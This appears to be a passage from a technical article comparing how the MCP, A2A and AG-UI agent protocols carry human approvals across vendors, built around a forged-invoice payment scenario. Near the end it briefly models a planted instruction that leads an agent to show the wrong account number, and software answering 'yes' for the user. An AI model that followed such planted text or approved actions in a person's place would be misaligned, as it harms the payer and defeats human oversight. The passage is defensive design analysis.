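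The protocols link a question to its answer only within a hop. Nadia's answer must name `ask-4`, vendor A's reply needs the identifier `task-92`, and vendor B's answer goes under the key `new_account`. Each vendor has to keep its own record of which identifiers belong together, even when both sides of a translation use MCP. For example, Amazon's gateway for MCP servers replaces the identifier of each request it forwards, according to AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway*.

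### The answer on its way back

| What Nadia does | AG-UI | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "Pay" | `resolved`, `approved: true` | "Yes, go ahead" | `accept`, `pay: true` |
| Presses "Don't pay" | `resolved`, `approved: false` | "No, don't pay it" | `decline`, or `accept` with `pay: false` |
| Closes the question | `cancelled` | No standard reply | `cancel`, or no reply |

AG-UI distinguishes a refusal from a dismissal, but in A2A both become a message in ordinary language or no message at all. If vendor A writes "The user did not approve the payment" in both cases, vendor B can't tell which of MCP's answers to send.

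Developers also disagree about what those answers mean. MCP defines `decline` as an explicit refusal. Tambo, a toolkit for adding AI to web applications, describes it as the user giving no input "but tool should continue". That makes sense for an optional username, but a payment server that treated `decline` the same way could pay after Nadia had said no.

Vendor C can protect itself by paying only after an `accept` with `pay: true`. Two libraries for building MCP servers take a similar approach. The guidance in mcp-use is to take irreversible steps only after the relevant acceptance. In django-stateless-mcp, an unanswered request doesn't count as confirmation, so the example tool deletes nothing without an answer. Under this rule, mixing up a refusal and a dismissal leads, at worst, to an extra prompt for Nadia.

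No such rule helps when she approves. Vendor C's server receives a valid approval for the account ending 7741, even though she never saw that number. If the invoice is forged, the company loses €48,000.

The record of the approval is also weak. Model Context Protocol requires servers to tie each question to the client and to a user's identity, and a remote server should take that identity from the client's login credentials when it can. Vendor B's agent supplied those credentials, so vendor C's log may name vendor B, or the account vendor B holds for Nadia's company, but not Nadia.

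### A reply after 45 minutes

Suppose vendor C's `requestState` is valid for 10 minutes and Nadia is in a meeting.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Vendor C's server sends the question, and it reaches Nadia's screen without a deadline |
| 10:10 | The `requestState` expires, but vendor C sends no notice |
| 10:45 | Nadia presses "Pay", and vendor A's assistant accepts the answer because the interrupt has no expiry time |
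| 10:46 | Vendor B's agent repeats the tool call, and vendor C's server rejects the old `requestState` |

Nadia has done everything correctly, but Harlow doesn't get paid. Her screen may show the payment as approved even though vendor B's task has failed, unless vendor A waits for the result before it reports success.

*Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a demonstration with an even shorter limit. An agent asks an operator to confirm a database change, and the server signs a `requestState` that lasts five minutes. The agent, built with LangGraph, saves its progress and can wait much longer. If the operator takes six minutes, the agent resumes normally but the server denies the change. Caldeira advises developers to keep the two mechanisms separate, since the saved progress is a convenience for the user and the server's check makes the action safe.

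Vendor C's server could also respond to the late answer with a new question and a fresh `requestState`. Vendor B's agent should send this question to Nadia instead of reusing the "yes" it already has, even though she will wonder why she has to approve the same payment twice. The new question may differ from the old one, for example because vendor C has since received a fraud warning about the account.

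A short expiry time limits how long someone could misuse an approval. Vendor C could instead let the approval last a day and check the account again just before paying.

The alternative is an MCP task with a lifetime of 60 minutes. If the server creates the task and sends its question at 10:00, Nadia's answer arrives at 10:45, 15 minutes before the task expires. But MCP counts the lifetime from the task's creation, not from the question. If vendor C first spends 20 minutes on fraud checks and sends the question at 10:20, a reply 45 minutes later arrives at 11:05, five minutes too late. To give Nadia 45 minutes, the server has to send the question within the first 15 minutes or extend the task's lifetime.

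A task also makes the deadline visible. Vendor B's agent can calculate from the task's creation time and lifetime that it may end at 11:00, and pass that time to Vendor A. Vendor A can put it in `expiresAt`, and Nadia's screen can show "Answer by 11:00".

Vendor C gets these benefits only if it creates the task before asking. A server that needs an answer before it creates the task, for example to decide whether to take the job, uses `requestState`, and the 10-minute limit applies again.

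### A stop sent after the payment has begun

Suppose that vendor C used a task and Nadia's approval arrived in time. The server sends the payment to the bank at 10:46. At 10:47, a colleague who has just phoned Harlow tells Nadia that the supplier hasn't changed banks, so Nadia presses Stop.

| Hop | Stop message | First reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's screen to vendor A | Vendor A's own format | Depends on vendor A |
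| Vendor A to vendor B | `CancelTask` | The task, which may still be working |
| Vendor B to vendor C | `tasks/cancel` | An empty acknowledgement |
| Vendor C to the bank | A recall request, outside all three protocols | The bank's decision |

Even if every vendor forwards the request immediately, the payment has already left vendor C. The MCP task will probably end as `completed`, and vendor B should then report its own task as completed, with the receipt. If vendor B reports the task as canceled as soon as it receives the acknowledgement, Nadia may believe the money is safe and not call the bank.

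The reason for the stop is also lost. A2A lets a client attach extra information to `CancelTask`, so vendor A could add "This account may be fraudulent". MCP's `tasks/cancel` defines only one field, the task's identifier. The warning should prompt vendor C to contact the bank, but it won't get past vendor B unless vendor C offers a separate tool for reporting fraud.

### Bridges between the protocols

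Several companies and open-source projects have published software that does part of what vendors A and B do here. The most faithful bridges pass messages on without translating them. Aklivity's MCP gateway relays an elicitation and its answer "without unwrapping or interpreting either one". The AWS gateway passes on `requestState` without storing it and leaves the server to check it.

That gateway also declares elicitation support to a server only if the client behind it supports elicitation. Vendor B can't easily do the same, because a standard A2A request has no field for whether the client can reach a person. Vendor B has to declare support without knowing whether a person can be reached, or declare none and never receive vendor C's question. When a client doesn't support elicitation, AWS suggests that the server skip the operation or use default values, but only skipping is safe for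 Nadia's payment.

Bridges between MCP and A2A exist in both directions. The Rust library a2a-mcp offers MCP tools to A2A agents, and its version 0.3.0 also presents A2A agents as MCP tools. A bridge of the second kind that forwards a paused task as an elicitation has to invent a form, because A2A doesn't specify which answers are possible. A single text box would work, but if a person typed "no" and submitted it, the bridge would receive an `accept`.

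Another bridge, described in KubeMQ's *Agent-bridge tools*, lets MCP clients send messages to A2A agents. It waits 60 seconds for a response by default and 300 seconds at most. That is long enough if the remote agent pauses its task and returns the question promptly. If the agent instead keeps the call open until someone answers, the call would time out long before Nadia returns from her meeting.

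Microsoft's tools use more than one format to carry an approval request to the user's screen. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI* explains that the .NET version turns the request into a call to a tool in the user's application, and the user's decision comes back as the tool's result. Microsoft (2026) describes a demonstration that uses interrupts and separates approvals from requests for information. The demonstration's approval window shows the tool's name and inputs, which is what Nadia needed. But that application runs the agents itself, so it has the inputs without having to get them from another company.

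Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) shows how much easier a shorter chain is. The agent is the MCP client and also talks to the user, so it can show them the server's name, the reason and the form directly.

### The protocols compared

The table applies shortened versions of the opening questions to each mechanism. "Yes" means the specification requires support for the feature, and "optional" means a vendor may provide it. "Part" means the specification covers only some cases or doesn't guarantee the result, and "no" means there is no standard way to do it.

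| Mechanism | Who is asking? | What will happen? | What state? | Refuse? | Amend? | Stop? | Redirect? | Enough context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-HumanTask | Optional | Optional | Yes | Optional | Optional | Part | No | Optional |
| MCP confirmation prompt | Optional | Optional | No | Optional | No | No | No | Optional |
| MCP elicitation | Yes | Optional | Part | Yes | Optional | No | No | Optional |
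| MCP Tasks | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes | Optional | Part | No | Optional |
| A2A paused task | Part | Optional | Yes | Optional | Optional | Part | Optional | Optional |
| AG-UI interrupt | Optional | Part | Part | Yes | Optional | No | No | Optional |
| MCP Apps and A2UI | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Each answer in the table applies to one hop, so a "yes" for MCP elicitation doesn't mean that Nadia sees vendor C's name. No mechanism has a "yes" for showing what will happen or for giving enough context, and the missing account number in Nadia's case was a failure of both. The protocols are better at reporting that work has stopped than at describing what the person is about to approve.

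Two patterns recur. Work can pause and resume without an open connection, and questions can be typed, meaning that they list the fields they expect so that software can draw a form. A2A has no standard format for typed questions, so the yes-or-no field in vendor C's question became a sentence at vendor B, and vendor A had to create a new yes-or-no field.

WS-HumanTask differs most from these protocols in who may answer and what happens if they don't. With WS-HumanTask, a task designer could have excluded Nadia from approving a payment she had requested and offered the task to two finance managers. If neither had started it by 10:30, an escalation could have reassigned it to the finance director. The reply could also have named the person who decided. MCP, A2A and AG-UI have no standard roles for approvers and no escalation, so vendor C's question goes to whoever is using vendor A's application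 and waits there.

WS-HumanTask is also more binding, because its processor must obey a withdrawal. The difference is partly that removing an item from an employee's list is much easier than recalling a bank transfer. WS-HumanTask wouldn't have solved the translation problem either, because it assumes a single processor.

### The argument for leaving the rest to hosts and extensions

One view is that the protocols already do enough. They can pause work, carry a question and return an answer, and applications and extensions can supply the rest. Vendor B could have added this structured part to its A2A message without any change to the protocol (the field names are invented, and the deadline assumes that vendor C used a task):

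```json
{
  "data": {
    "askedBy": "Vendor C",
    "action": "send_payment",
    "payee": "Harlow Ltd",
    "amount": "48000.00 EUR",
    "account": "ending 7741",
    "previousAccount": "ending 2093",
    "answerBy": "2026-10-07T11:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Vendor A could have shown all of this to Nadia, so the vendors' choices caused the loss, not a technical limit. A payment also needs different details from a hiring decision or a server restart, and a general protocol can't list them all. The history of WS-HumanTask supports this view too. The specification standardized roles, deadlines and escalation in detail, but too few companies declared that they used it.

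An A2A agent can also mark an extension as required. It must then return an error to any client that doesn't declare support for that extension. T-Systems requires its own "governed execution" extension on its agent platform, which uses AG-UI for people and A2A for other agents. Vendor B could likewise use a required extension to refuse payment jobs from assistants that can't display the account number.

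The weakness is that companies choose different formats. When a task needs authorization, MuleSoft puts the details under `authChallenge` in a structured part of the message. The library a2a-rust defines a metadata format for the same purpose, with fields such as the address the user should visit. An assistant that checks only one of these places will miss details in the other. A required extension also binds only the two sides of a hop, so vendor C can't use one to control what vendor A displays.

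### The argument for guarantees from end to end

The opposing view is that an approval needs protection all the way from the system that will act to the person who decides. In Nadia's case, every vendor could follow its protocols and her approval would still apply to an account she hadn't seen. Better rules for each hop wouldn't prevent this as long as any company in the middle is allowed to rewrite the question.

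An end-to-end design would let vendor B forward the question and add its own explanation, but not replace the original. Vendor C would sign the payee, amount, account and deadline. Vendor A would check the signature and display those values, and Nadia's device would sign her answer together with them. Vendor C would then pay only if the signed values matched the payment. European banks must already link a customer's approval to the amount and payee in a similar way.

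MCP's URL mode offers something close to this today. Vendor C could show Nadia both account numbers on its own passkey-protected page, and vendors A and B would carry only the link. But vendor C has to recognize Nadia when she opens the page, and it has only the identity that vendor B supplied. Nadia would need her own account with vendor C, or vendor C would need a trustworthy way to connect her to vendor B's request. She may also never have heard of vendor C. An employee might reasonably refuse to approve €48,000 on an unfamiliar website, or might carelessly approve it on a fake one.

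Some proposed authorizations would cover a whole chain. AGNTCY's proposed task authorization would also name the person who approved and the agents acting for that person, so vendor C could check for itself that Nadia had approved. A version for payments would also need to include the amount and the account. But the authorization protects only what happens after the approval. If Nadia's screen leaves out the account number, she can still give a signed authorization for a payment to the wrong account.

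*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026) proposes instead that the agent collect all the permissions a workflow needs and request them together, so the user consents once. This reduces the number of prompts, but here Nadia would have consented too early. When she asked for the payment, neither she nor vendor A's assistant knew that the account had changed. Her consent to "make payments" would have covered the new account unless vendor C still asked about it separately.

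### Both arguments applied to Nadia's payment

The table compares two approaches. In the first, all three vendors support the same extension, and in the second, both the question and the answer are signed. The comparison assumes that only Nadia can use her signing key.

| Problem | Shared extension | Signed question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor B leaves out the account number | Vendor A can detect the missing field | Vendor A can detect it |
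| A planted instruction makes vendor B's agent show the old account number | Not detected | Vendor A can detect it |
| Software at vendor B answers "yes" for Nadia | Not detected | Vendor C can detect it |
| Nadia replies after 45 minutes | She can see the deadline | She can see the deadline |
| Vendor A's screen shows the wrong account | Not detected | Not detected, unless her device shows the values itself |
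| Nadia approves without reading | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Nadia presses Stop after the bank has the money | Not prevented | Not prevented |

For a company that trusts its vendors and mainly wants to avoid mistakes, a shared extension would fix most of what went wrong and would be easier to introduce. The two designs differ when a system in the middle is dishonest or has been deceived. That danger is realistic here because the agent that reads a forged invoice also writes the question about it.

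The extra protection has drawbacks. Vendor B may not want its customers to know which payment company it uses, and every vendor would have to manage keys and agree on what to sign. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a question about date formats, but they are small compared with the possible loss on a first payment of €48,000 to a new account. The signature needs to cover only a few values, and vendors could keep their own formats for everything else.
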